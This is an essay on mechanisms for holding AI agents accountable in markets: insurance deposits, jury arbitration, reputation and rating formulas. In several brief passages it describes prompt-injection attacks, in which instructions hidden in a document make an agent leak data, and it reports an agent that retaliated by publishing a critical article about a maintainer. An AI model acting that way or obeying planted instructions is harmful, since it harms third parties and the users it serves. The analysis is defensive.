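A provider might promise that its agent will not delete files without permission, or will send email only to people on a list. A program can check such promises about an agent's conduct if it has a reliable record of what the agent did. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system on this principle in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. Despite its name, the system has no insurer, and claims are paid from the provider's own deposit.

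1. The provider registers a promise in a smart contract, along with a program that tests for violations, a fixed payout, and a reserve to fund it. In one example, the payout is 0.1 ETH and the reserve is 1 ETH. The contract stores hashes of the test and its settings, so the provider cannot change them later.
2. While the agent works, software in its harness (the program that connects the model to its tools) records each tool call, its result and any permission the user gave. After every record, the software signs a checkpoint, a hash of the session so far, and sends it to the user. It also posts checkpoints to a blockchain, by default after ten records or 30 seconds. The records themselves stay with the provider because they may contain private data.
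3. A user who believes that the agent broke the promise files a challenge, posts a bond and attaches the latest signed checkpoint. The contract sets the payout aside.
4. The provider has three days to send its records to the verifier. The verifier compares them with the checkpoints and runs the test.
5. If the test finds a violation, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the payout returns to the reserve and the provider receives the user's bond. A provider that sends no records, or records that do not match the checkpoints, loses as if it had broken the promise.

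Treating missing records as proof of guilt takes away the reason to destroy them. It can also punish an honest provider, because a crash may erase records that the user's checkpoint covers.

Hua and colleagues ran 16 test challenges on the Base blockchain, and filing one cost about half a cent in fees. In two of the challenges, the provider had deleted an unauthorised action from its records before posting the records' final hash. The user won the challenge in which they had a signed checkpoint and lost the other, in which they had none.

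They then applied the tests to recorded runs from three benchmarks. AgentDojo exposes agents to prompt injection, τ³-bench simulates airline and retail customer service, and ClawsBench simulates office work. The system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any and raised a false alarm in 6.7% of clean runs. It missed many violations because whether the user had approved an action was clear only from the ordinary conversation, which the tests could not read. After the researchers changed two of the benchmarks to produce more structured records, such as a user's approval of one exact action, the overall detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false-alarm rate to 7.4%.

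These rates can go straight into the bond condition for a gain of 60.

| Runs | Violations caught (*p*) | False alarms (*q*) | Smallest bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three benchmarks, original records | 63.6% | 6.7% | 105 |
| All three benchmarks, structured records | 79.8% | 7.4% | 83 |
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash model | 94.4% | 7.2% | 69 |
| ClawsBench, original records | 37.5% | 5.9% | 190 |
| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B model, original records | 19.2% | 8.3% | 552 |

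False alarms would cost an honest provider an average of 7 per job with a bond of 105, and about 6 with a bond of 83. A profit of 40 would cover either amount. In the last row, false alarms would cost 46 per job, so no bond would work at a price of 100, though that row's false-alarm rate is based on a single mistake in 12 clean runs.

The pooled bonds are only illustrations. Rates in the table vary by test, so the pooled rate depends on the mix of tests, and 427 of the 709 violating runs come from AgentDojo, where detection was easiest. The labels for τ³-bench and ClawsBench are also uncertain, because a majority vote of three language models determined which runs broke a rule. In a sample of 30 ClawsBench runs, that vote caught only one of the five violations that human annotators identified. Most importantly, the agents in these tests broke rules by mistake or because an attack fooled them.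 A provider that set out to cheat would choose breaches that the records do not show, so *p* would probably be lower.

The false alarms show how an innocent agent can lose its bond. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed in her address. When the agent did so, the system flagged a violation because the address was not on the structured list of allowed recipients. Fifteen of the 22 false alarms with structured records arose this way, from information that appeared only in ordinary text. The other seven arose from ambiguous rules. One rule, meant to stop agents getting stuck in loops, required them to change strategy after more than three identical requests, and the test also flagged an agent that reread a document several times around an edit.

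The system also depends on strong assumptions. The verifier must be honest and prompt, although Hua and colleagues suggest that cryptographic proofs could replace the verifier. The provider must install the recording software unmodified and make it cover every tool, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the software or invent approvals. A careless company with a reputation to protect might well meet these conditions, but a client has little reason to expect that an anonymous provider would, since it could alter the software before the job begins.

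Bindschaedler and colleagues are stricter about evidence. Recourse settles a claim automatically only if an outside infrastructure company has signed the records or anyone can reproduce them from public data. Records signed by the operator's own software go to arbitration. The rule is sensible but hard to meet, as even their own test environments produced only records of the weaker kind.

### Juries paid to agree

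Neither system can assess quality. Hua and colleagues mention an agent that published a critical article about a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Records can prove that the agent published the article, but no simple test can show whether it was defamatory.

A single evaluator can make such judgements, but a cheat can bribe it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, adds that a provider could secretly own the evaluator or flood the pool of candidates with evaluators it controls. The survey's remedies include bonds and random selection, which were also discussed for ERC-8183.

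Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and a larger stake raises the chance of selection. Jurors earn a fee if they vote with the majority and lose part of their stake if they vote against it. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who cannot communicate can still coordinate on an answer that stands out. If each juror expects the others to vote for the truth, each profits most by doing the same.

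*Accord* (2026), a design for similar juries on the Solana blockchain, gives the example of a dispute over 2,000 USDC in escrow. Filing the dispute costs 20 USDC, of which 15 goes into a pot for the jurors and 5 into a bounty pool. Three jurors each stake at least 1,000 units, and the losing side has 72 hours to appeal. If two jurors agree with the final ruling, each receives 7 USDC and a share of what the third one loses. The filing cost is 1% of the amount in dispute, but in the running deal it would be a fifth of the price and half of an honest provider's profit.

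*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies voting and slashing to audits of AI reasoning. Programs, language models and human experts check separate parts of an agent's reasoning, and the system combines their votes, weighted by stake. Auditors who vote against the consensus risk a penalty. Huang and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the result is correct even if up to 30% of participants are hostile, and that honest auditors profit while malicious ones lose money. On benchmarks, the system reached 72.4% accuracy, 4 to 18% better than the alternatives they tested.

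Even if everyone is honest, penalties for disagreement reward a juror for predicting the other votes, which may take less work than studying the evidence. A juror who spends an hour on a report and finds a subtle error can lose money to two jurors who skimmed it. If the consensus is right 72.4% of the time, the penalties in the remaining cases may fall on auditors who were right. Auditors built on the same language model are also likely to make the same mistakes, and Huang and colleagues list correlated errors among the limits of their analysis.

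*TAO* pays its committee members a fixed amount whatever they decide. This removes the pressure to conform, but also the financial reason to look carefully.

### How to bribe a jury for nothing

In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a more serious weakness, the "P + epsilon" attack. P is the fee that a juror earns by voting with the majority, and epsilon is any small extra amount.

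Suppose a provider has delivered nothing and three jurors must decide whether the client gets its 100 back. Each juror earns 5 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The provider publishes a smart contract that promises 6 to any juror who votes for the provider and is in the minority.

| A juror votes for | Both others vote for the client | Both others vote for the provider |
|---|---|---|
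| The client | 5 | 0 |
| The provider | 6 | 5 |

Voting for the provider pays more in both columns, and if the other two jurors split, either vote earns 5. All three jurors therefore vote for the provider, which wins the case and pays no bribe because no one is in the minority. It only has to lock up 6, because a jury of three has at most one minority voter. Slashing minority jurors does not prevent this, because if they also lose 10, the provider can promise 16 and still pay nothing.

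Jurors can defend against the bribe by splitting their votes. Two vote for the client, while the third votes for the provider and collects the 6, so the briber pays without changing the ruling. Neither of the two would gain by switching, because the provider would then win and the juror who switched would still receive 5. But the three must agree on who takes the bribe, which is difficult for strangers drawn at random.

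Appeals are another defence against bribery. Kleros lets the loser appeal repeatedly, each time to a jury about twice as large. Juries of 7, 15 and 31 could have up to 3, 7 and 15 minority voters, so the provider would have to lock up 18, then 42, then 90. With 63 jurors it would need 186, more than the deal is worth. Appeals can make bribery impractical in large disputes, but 63 jurors at 5 each would cost 315 in fees, which is more than the amount at stake in a dispute over 100.

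Supporters of juries also argue that jurors own the court's token, which would lose value if its rulings were for sale. That gives a juror who owns many tokens some reason to refuse a bribe, but a juror who owns few bears only a small part of the loss and keeps the whole bribe. A simpler objection to the attack is that some people will not take bribes. The argument for the attack depends on every juror caring only about money and trusting the briber's contract. Finding out how many jurors fit that description would take evidence about actual jurors.

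*Accord* accepts that an attacker with enough money can capture a jury. It sets the safe limit for a dispute at the cost of bribing jurors or acquiring a majority of the stake, whichever is lower. It seems right to treat juries as able to protect a deal only up to a certain value.

### False claims and provoked breaches

A client that received good work may still file a claim, hoping the verifier wrongly finds a breach. Suppose a successful claim wins the provider's bond of 105, and the verifier has the pooled error rates from the first row of the benchmark table. A false claim then succeeds 6.7% of the time and wins about 7 on average. If the client must post a deposit of 8 and forfeit it on losing, it forfeits about 7.50 on average, so false claims lose money overall. A real victim would still claim, because it would gain about 64 on average. If the forfeited deposit goes to the provider,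 as in verifiable agent insurance, the provider also roughly breaks even on false claims.

This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random. A client that knows what triggers them can cause them deliberately and do far better than the calculation suggests. It could ask the agent to email an address that appears only in the conversation, wait for the agent to comply, and then report the email as a violation. A provider can protect itself by having its agent refuse any action without a structured approval, but this makes the agent more annoying for everyone else to use.

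Larger claim bonds deter more abuse, but they also deter some real victims from complaining. Under the matching bond that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a client that has already lost 100 might have to post another 80 or so to complain. If it has little money or weak evidence, it may accept the loss.

Some people will pay to cause trouble, which is known as griefing. In verifiable agent insurance, every claim ties up part of the provider's reserve until the verdict, so later claims may have to wait for money. Hua and colleagues limit what one session can drain by allowing only one payout per promise in each session. But a user can withdraw a claim and recover the bond if the verifier has not ruled after ten days, so a slow verifier makes this kind of griefing almost free. In arbitration, Kleros makes the loser cover the winner's fees. Bindschaedler and colleagues rely on this rule to discourage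 frivolous disputes but did not test it. In their simulation, the system rejected 58% of valid claims when colluding challengers captured half the votes.

A client can also provoke a real breach. It might hide instructions in a document that make the agent send data to a forbidden address, then collect the payout. Hua and colleagues would let the client keep the money, on the principle that an agent should follow its rules whatever a user tells it. This gives providers a strong reason to build robust agents, but it also rewards clients for exploiting weaknesses. In AgentDojo's 949 combinations of task and attack, the attack succeeded 266 times against GLM-4.7-Flash and 161 times against Qwen3-30B-A3B, both fairly small models. If a session costs 26 cents, the average x402 payment, and the payout is $105, an attack that works once in a hundred tries brings in about a dollar per try. Providers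 can respond with smaller payouts or narrower promises, but both leave real victims with less.

The provider can exploit the same weakness. If it finds a reliable way to make its own agent misbehave, it can open sessions with itself, file claims and move the reserve back to its own wallet before real victims file theirs. The contract pays claims in the order users file them, so the provider cannot jump ahead of a victim who has already filed. Hua and colleagues point out that everyone could see the empty reserve and the provider would lose its reputation, but this would not deter an anonymous provider that has no reputation to lose.

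## Reputation: when future business outweighs the gain from cheating

A provider has a reputation to lose only if its record brings in business. Economists therefore treat a reputation as an asset, worth the extra future income it brings its owner. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) compares it to a bond, because a trader that cheats loses the asset.

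### How patient an agent has to be

Suppose a provider gets the running deal once per period, and every client refuses to hire it again after a single fraud. An honest provider earns 40 now, 40 next period and so on. With a discount factor of δ, that income is worth 40/(1 − δ) today. A cheat earns 100 once. Honesty pays at least as well when

40/(1 − δ) ≥ 100,

which means that δ must be at least 0.6.

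If clients find out about a fraud only with probability *p*, a cheat has that chance of losing its later income, which is worth 40δ/(1 − δ). The provider stays honest when

*p* × 40δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 60.

The provider needs a discount factor of at least 0.75 if clients catch half of all frauds (*p* = 0.5), about 0.94 if they catch 10%, and 0.65 if they catch 80%. False accusations also raise the threshold, because they make a clean record less valuable. If clients catch 80% of frauds but also wrongly shun an honest provider after 5% of its jobs, the threshold rises from 0.65 to 0.69.

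At a discount factor of 0.9, the provider's later business is worth 360. Its reputation deters fraud as effectively as a bond of 360 would, without locking up any capital. Reputation can also reduce the bond a provider needs. If a verifier catches one cheat in ten and never accuses the innocent, a provider with no reputation needs a bond of 600, while one that would also lose business worth 360 needs a bond of only 240.

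A client should rely on the record only for jobs where the provider would gain less than that 360 by cheating. On a job seven times the usual size, the provider would gain 420 by cheating, so a long history of small jobs does not make it safe to prepay for a very large one.

For an agent that works every day, interest is only a small part of the discount factor. The chance that the agent will get another job matters more. A provider with a 50% chance of being out of business next period has a discount factor of at most 0.5, so it does better to cheat in the running deal.

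If everyone knows that a provider will shut down after ten jobs, it has no later income to lose on the tenth. It would cheat on that job, so no client will prepay for it. The provider then has nothing to lose by cheating on the ninth job either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, point out that no price is high enough to prevent this. However, the argument only works if clients know the final date. If they know only that the provider will stop some day, hiring it can still be worthwhile on average, although a few unlucky clients will turn out to be its last. An honest agent that announces its retirement date could therefore lose business long before that date. A bond would help, because the provider gets it back only after finishing the last job.

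### From repeat customers to strangers

These calculations do not require the same client to come back. Milgrom and colleagues prove that traders who change partners every time can still keep each other honest, as long as each can find out how the next partner has behaved. New partners then punish a trader for having cheated others.

Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) models traders who meet at random, cannot recognise each other and see only their own deals. Either side of a deal can cheat. All traders start out honest, but once cheated, a trader cheats everyone it deals with from then on. Its victims do the same, so cheating spreads until it reaches the trader that started it. A trader that cares enough about its future deals would therefore rather stay honest. Wolitzky's *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) explains that cheating spreads quickly even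 in a large market because the number of cheating traders grows exponentially at first.

The scheme is fragile, since one accidental breach eventually ruins the market for everyone. Pei (2023) points out in *Lecture 16* that a trader that has just met its first cheat may also prefer to stay honest for a while, to slow the spread of cheating that would hurt it too. This weakens the threat meant to deter fraud. In 1994 Glenn Ellison dealt with both problems by adding random amnesties, in which everyone disregards the past and starts again at occasional times set by a public draw.

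Amnesties don't help against agents that always cheat. Wolitzky describes a proof, from joint work with Takuo Sugaya, for markets where each trader has a small, independent chance of being such an agent. If the market is large enough, average earnings fall almost to what they would be if everyone cheated, however patient the other traders are. One more cheat among many hardly changes what anyone experiences, so a rational trader can cheat without consequences. A permissionless market is likely to contain some broken or hostile agents, so this result is more relevant to it than Kandori's optimistic one.

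Contagion also works badly between buyers and sellers. A client that has lost 100 to one provider has no reason to stop buying, because nearly all the others are honest and it still expects to gain 50 from the next. Pei covers a later strategy, by Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz, that does work in such markets, but it includes a long phase in which every seller deliberately does poor work while the buyers keep paying. A real market seems unlikely to adopt it.

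A second, more practical result in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* is that traders can sustain any mutually beneficial arrangement if each carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with its conduct. A reputation ledger could supply these labels, but only if traders have a reason to report frauds and to check the record before dealing.

### A record-keeper without police

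Victims have little reason to report cheating, because they have already lost their money and gain nothing by warning others. Traders also have little reason to check a stranger's record, because checking costs something and mostly benefits other people by deterring fraud in general. In a model by Milgrom and colleagues, a private judge called the "law merchant" solves both problems without any power to seize property.

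1. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against it.
2. The two then trade, and either can cheat.
3. A victim can pay to bring a complaint, but only if it made the inquiry in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat can pay or refuse. The judge keeps a record of unpaid judgments only.

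Traders make the inquiry because a trader that skips it cannot complain if it is cheated, and its partner, knowing this, will cheat. Victims complain because they expect damages. Cheats pay the damages because nobody will deal honestly with a trader that has an unpaid judgment.

Suppose each side of the running deal pays 4 for its inquiry and the discount factor is 0.9. The provider then earns 36 per job, and its future business is worth 324. Damages must be at least 60 to cancel the gain from cheating, but no more than 324, or a cheat would leave the market instead of paying. A full refund of 100 is within this range, and a client will claim it as long as complaining costs less than 100.

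The system can work despite high costs. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating earns seven times as much as an honest deal, a complaint costs three times the honest profit, and half of any damages a cheat pays is lost in transfer. A discount factor of 0.9 is still enough to keep traders honest. Because nobody cheats when the system works, traders pay for inquiries but never for complaints or damages.

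All this assumes an honest judge. Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who demands a bribe and threatens to report a false debt if the trader refuses. Traders can defeat this threat if they expect anyone who pays once to face further demands. A judge who takes money to hide a real debt is a harder problem. A public blockchain would make it difficult to hide a recorded debt, but it would not stop the judge from ruling falsely.

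The model is set at the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) found evidence of a different system there. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts, and from the 1170s they also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also take disputes to town and church courts. The model may still be right about incentives, but the fairs are poor evidence that strangers can trade on reputation alone.

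### Why clients must pay more than cost

In the running example, an honest provider earns 40 per job. In a competitive market, rivals would undercut each other until the price approached the cost of 60. Honest work would then earn almost nothing, so a good record would be worth almost nothing, but a provider could still gain 60 by cheating.

Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers must keep paying a premium above cost, which they liken to "protection money". In the running example, the size of the premium depends on how patient the provider is and how often clients discover fraud.

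| Discount factor | Lowest safe price if clients discover every fraud | Lowest safe price if they discover half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 67 | 73 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 180 |

The last price is more than the 150 the work is worth, so no deal is possible at that price. Elsewhere in the table, a bid below the safe price is a reason not to hire the provider. Client agents that always take the cheapest offer would push the profit from honest work towards zero and remove providers' reason to stay honest.

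A lasting premium should attract new providers, but Klein and Leffler argue that they need not compete it away by cutting prices, because buyers who understand the incentives refuse to pay less than the safe price. Newcomers instead compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising or an expensive sign with the firm's name. At a price of 67 and a discount factor of 0.9, an honest provider's income is worth about 67 in total, so a newcomer can spend up to that much to enter. The spending also reassures buyers, because the firm can recover it only by staying in business. Klein and Leffler assume that a firm caught cheating cannot return under a new name, which is a much stronger assumption for software agents than for shops.

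### What the record must contain

The law merchant's record shows only whether each trader has an unpaid judgment. A broader record can penalize an agent for rightly refusing to deal. If a translation agent turns away a client known for taking work and not paying, and the ledger counts refusals against the agent, the agent loses reputation for helping to enforce the rules.

Evolutionary biologists have studied this problem with a simple game in which players can give up some of their own payoff to help a stranger. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a rule called image scoring, under which helping always raises a player's score and refusing always lowers it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research that found the rule unstable. A player who refuses to help a cheat lowers its own score, so it does better to help, and cheats go unpunished.

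Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight rules, known as the "leading eight", that are more stable than image scoring. These rules also consider who the recipient was. The table compares image scoring with two of them, simple standing and stern judging.

| What the player did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped someone in good standing | Good | Good | Good |
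| Refused someone in good standing | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped someone in bad standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused someone in bad standing | Bad | Good | Good |

Both alternatives excuse the translation agent. Stern judging goes further and would condemn an agent that accepted the job.

To apply either rule, a ledger must record the other party's standing as well as the refusal. Each judgement then depends on earlier ones, so honest agents can lose standing when observers disagree. Suppose A and B are honest, C is a cheat, and B has missed C's fraud. When A refuses to deal with C, B regards the refusal as unjustified and refuses to deal with A. D knows about the fraud and still trusts A, so D now thinks badly of B.

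In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues studied players who kept private opinions of one another and sometimes misperceived what others did. Most of the "leading eight" strategies were no longer stable, and cooperation could fall considerably even when one of them became established.

A public ledger reduces disagreements about an agent's reputation by giving everyone the same entries, but they can return if markets keep separate ledgers or clients trust different reviewers. The law merchant's approach looks safer for agent markets, which would mean recording when an agent breaches an agreement it accepted, but not when it declines a job.

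### What buyers pay for a good record

In theory, a good record must earn more. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) tested this in the first randomised field experiment on an online reputation system. John Swanson, a postcard dealer and co-author, had an eBay account with a score above 2,000 and one negative review. He prepared 200 pairs of similar lots of vintage postcards. A random draw decided which lot in each pair to sell through that account and which to sell through one of his seven new accounts. The two lots had the same starting price and went on sale in different weeks. Buyers got the same service from every account and had no obvious way to tell that one dealer ran them all.

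After dropping two pairs with pricing mistakes, the researchers found that the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new ones 56%. Allowing for unsold lots, they estimated that buyers would pay the established account 8.1% more, or about $1.23 at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Some of the difference may come from bidders who already knew the seller, since known former customers accounted for 24% of the bidding on the established account's lots and 11% on the new accounts' lots.

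In a second experiment, the researchers used sham buyers to leave one or two negative reviews on three of the new accounts. They compared these with new accounts that had none, using 35 pairs of lots. The accounts with negative reviews sold 14 lots and the others 16, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. The sample was small and the reviews were vague, but Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and never opened the reviews. Consistent with this explanation, another study found that the percentage of negative reviews affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003.

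Buyers who ignored those reviews missed a useful warning. Among eBay sales on one day in 1999 by sellers with 5 to 20 positive reviews, 0.71% received a neutral or negative review if the seller had none before. If the seller already had one, the figure was 2.5%, although that rests on only seven bad sales. A client agent can easily read a seller's whole history, so it could make better use of these warnings than eBay's buyers did.

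Earlier studies of eBay sales mostly found that sellers with better records got higher prices, but the results varied widely. In one study of coins, a third negative review cut the price by 11%. Three studies found no effect from positive reviews. Most of these studies compared different sellers, so better goods or quicker answers to questions could explain some of the price differences. In a laboratory experiment that Resnick and colleagues cite, showing strangers each other's past conduct made them more trusting and more honest, but repeated dealing with the same partner had a larger effect.

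A premium of 8.1% would be worth about 8 per job in the running deal. If an agent that cheated could start again as a newcomer but never regained the premium, it would lose about 73 at a discount factor of 0.9, more than the 60 it gained. If it could rebuild its record in ten jobs, it would lose only about 47, and cheating would be profitable. Resnick and colleagues could not determine whether eBay's premium was large enough to deter fraud, because they had no data on how much sellers could gain by cheating or how often they could cheat before losing a strong reputation.

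## Scores: how ratings are collected and combined into a number

Many client agents will rely on a single number, as eBay's buyers seem to have done, so how it is computed matters. Suppose provider P has five ratings from two clients, Q and R. A rating of 1 means good work, and 0 means the client paid and got nothing useful.

| Days ago | Client | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Q | 1 |
| 9 | Q | 1 |
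| 6 | Q | 1 |
| 3 | Q | 1 |
| 0 | R | 0 |

### The plain average

P's average is 0.8, above the two-thirds a client needs before prepaying in the running deal. The average would be the same if P had failed its first job instead of its latest, or if it had 400 good ratings out of 500.

A single rating can also move an average to any value if the ledger accepts ratings of any size. If a provider has *n* ratings that average *m*, a further rating of (*n* + 1)τ − *nm* makes the average τ. A sixth rating of −4 would take P from 0.8 to 0. The ERC-8004 registry allows positive or negative values up to 10³⁸ in size. Xiong and colleagues calculate that its most-rated agent, with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, would drop to zero after one rating of about −155,000. A fixed scale prevents this, but Xiong and colleagues find that five or fewer top ratings would still lift most agents above a high threshold.

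Even honest raters use the same scale differently. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent at work. The two-week period when a recording was made explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. One reviewer gave much lower scores than a colleague on the same batches, yet flagged fewer critical failures. A provider's average can therefore change just because different clients hire it. The study recommends having two reviewers score some of the same work, but in an agent market usually only one client sees each job.

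### Recent evidence and thin evidence

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a rating service for agents, tools and data sources that accounts for the age and amount of evidence. Cairn's formula adapts an older method named after the Beta distribution, which represents uncertainty about a success rate.

1. Every provider starts with α = 1 and β = 1, as if it already had one success and one failure.
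2. A rating *s* between 0 and 1 adds *s* to α and 1 − *s* to β. The rater can reduce the weight of weak evidence, for example to a half if it inspected a tool without using it.
3. The influence of each rating halves every three days.
4. The estimated success rate is μ = α/(α + β).
5. If *n* is the total weight that the ratings still have, confidence is *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3), and the score is *c*μ + (1 − *c*)/2. This last step is called shrinkage, because it pulls the score towards one half when evidence is thin.

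Q's four ratings of P now weigh 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, or 0.94 in total, while R's weighs 1. That makes α 1.94 and β 2, so μ is 0.49, confidence is 0.39 and the score is 0.50.

| Method | P failed its latest job | P failed its first job |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beta with shrinkage, no decay | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Beta with shrinkage and decay | 0.50 | 0.59 |

A single rating of zero lowers an unrated provider's score only from 0.5 to 0.458, so one hostile or mistaken client can do little harm. Cairn also publishes its confidence in each score, which distinguishes a provider with no record from one with a mixed record, and it does not recommend providers with confidence below 0.3.

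Fast decay limits how high a provider's score can rise. A flawless provider rated once every three days never scores above 0.60, and one rated daily never scores above 0.72. A client with a two-thirds threshold would turn away the first provider however long it had worked honestly. Bad ratings also lose their influence quickly, since a zero has only 1/32 of its original weight after 15 days. A longer half-life would fix both problems, but the score would then respond more slowly when a good provider turned bad.

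### Cairn's simulations

Chard and colleagues tested the formula in a simulated market. In each interaction, one agent picks another, gives it a task, checks whether the answer is right and posts a rating. They averaged the results over 100 random runs and used slightly stronger shrinkage than the live service does (5 instead of 3).

| Type of agent | Its work | Its ratings of others |
|---|---|---|
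| Honest | Always right | Truthful |
| Faulty | Right some of the time | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for everyone |
| Colluder | Right only for its own group | 1 for its group, 0 for others |
| Camouflaged | Right at first, then always wrong | Truthful |

The final scores of faulty agents differed from their true success rates by only 0.017 on average. Scores this accurate require many recent ratings, unless the true rate is near one half. The system flagged 95% of camouflaged agents within the simulated period and the rest when the researchers extended it. Clients then mostly avoided a flagged agent, but they tried it again as its bad ratings faded, and the system flagged it again only after it had failed them.

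How well the system detected liars depended heavily on how clients chose providers. Chard and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 if the system flags every liar and nobody else. It was 1.00 when clients chose at random and 0.94 when they favoured agents with higher reputation scores without excluding anyone. It fell to 0.07 when clients hired only agents above a minimum reputation score and confidence, because nobody hired the suspects and produced evidence against them. Clients didn't necessarily get worse work, since the filter also kept them away from suspects, but a market of very cautious clients produces little evidence about agents who are new or doubtful.

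Slander hardly affected honest agents while slanderers were a minority. As slanderers approached half of the population, the system began to mark nearly all honest agents as bad. Detection of colluding groups also fell sharply once colluders were the majority. Relying on an honest majority is a weak safeguard in a market where one party can run many identities. The simulation's conditions are also easier than a real market's, because every client can tell immediately whether an answer is right.

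### Weighting raters by their own standing

Cairn's scores don't depend on who the rater is. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes an algorithm for file-sharing networks that gives more influence to raters that others trust.

For each pair of agents, the algorithm subtracts the bad jobs that rater *j* reports about agent *k* from the good ones, and counts a negative result as zero. It divides each result by the rater's total, so that every rater has one vote to share out, and *c*ⱼₖ is the part that *j* gives to *k*. Trust then flows from raters to the agents they rate well, round after round, until the numbers settle:

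new *t*ₖ = (1 − *a*) × (sum over all *j* of *c*ⱼₖ*t*ⱼ) + *ap*ₖ.

Here *t* is an agent's trust. In every round, a fixed share *a* of all trust goes to a few pre-trusted agents, and *p*ₖ is agent *k*'s part of that share. If a rater has nobody to vouch for, its vote also goes to the pre-trusted agents.

Suppose, in the earlier example of P's ratings, that P and Q are partners in fraud and P has rated Q well in return. R has rated nobody well. In the table, *a* is 0.2 once R is pre-trusted.

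| Situation | P's trust | Q's trust | R's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-trusted agents, and R's vote goes to all three equally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| R is pre-trusted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R is pre-trusted, and Q has done one good job for it | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Without a pre-trusted agent, P and Q pass trust back and forth and never return any to R, the only honest rater. If R is pre-trusted, Q's four good ratings of P have no effect, because R places no trust in Q. In the last row, Q has done one honest job for R, so R's trust passes through Q to P. R's complaint about P doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm treats a bad experience the same as no experience. The three scores always add up to 1, so they rank agents but don't estimate the chance that P will deliver.

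Kamvar and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated networks. When 40% of participants colluded to spread fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake if users chose sources at random, and about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Colluders did better by mixing in real files. When they made up a little over a quarter of participants, their best mix was half real and half fake, which made 28% of downloads fake. They could also divide the work, with some members sharing only real files and vouching for the others, as Q does for P. They then needed about 400 real uploads to get 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 if every member mixed real and fake files. EigenTrust does not address a participant that sends a virus once in a hundred requests and behaves well otherwise.

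The pre-trusted agents are essential, and Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. In a permissionless market, whoever picks these agents influences every score, which brings back something like an operator.

### Why rate, and why tell the truth?

Rating takes effort and mostly helps other clients, yet people left feedback on more than half of the transactions in a large 1999 sample from eBay. Software can make rating nearly effortless for agents. For example, Cairn's add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a small language model to rate the agent's tool calls automatically.

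Chard and colleagues tried such automatic judges on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One model rated three comments from each of 5,000 agents. Its ratings had almost no correlation with karma, the platform's own popularity score. A second model re-rated 3,306 of the comments, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the first model's, though the two agreed less on middling comments. This shows that popularity is a poor substitute for a review. However, the two models may make the same mistakes, and nobody checked whether low-rated agents were untrustworthy.

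If clients don't leave ratings because it takes effort, a market could pay them to, but a flat payment also rewards clients that rate at random. Paying clients for agreeing with one another doesn't work either. A client that gets bad work from a popular provider expects the next client to be satisfied, so it earns more by giving a good rating.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed a better payment rule, called peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, which *Management Science* published in 2005. The ledger uses each client's report to forecast what another client will report about the same provider, and pays the first client according to how accurate the forecast is.

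Suppose half of all providers are careful and do good work 85% of the time, and the others are careless and do good work 45% of the time. After a good job, a client should expect the next client to report good work with probability 0.71. After a bad job, the figure is 0.54. The ledger pays 2 plus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other client's actual report. (The 2 only keeps payments positive.)

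| Client reports | Payment if the other client reports "good" | Payment if the other client reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.66 | 0.76 |
| Bad | 1.38 | 1.23 |

After a bad job, a client who reports honestly earns about 1.31 on average (0.54 × 1.38 + 0.46 × 1.23), compared with 1.24 for falsely reporting "good". After a good job, a client earns 1.40 for an honest report and 1.33 for a false "bad". Each client therefore does best by reporting honestly, as long as the others do too.

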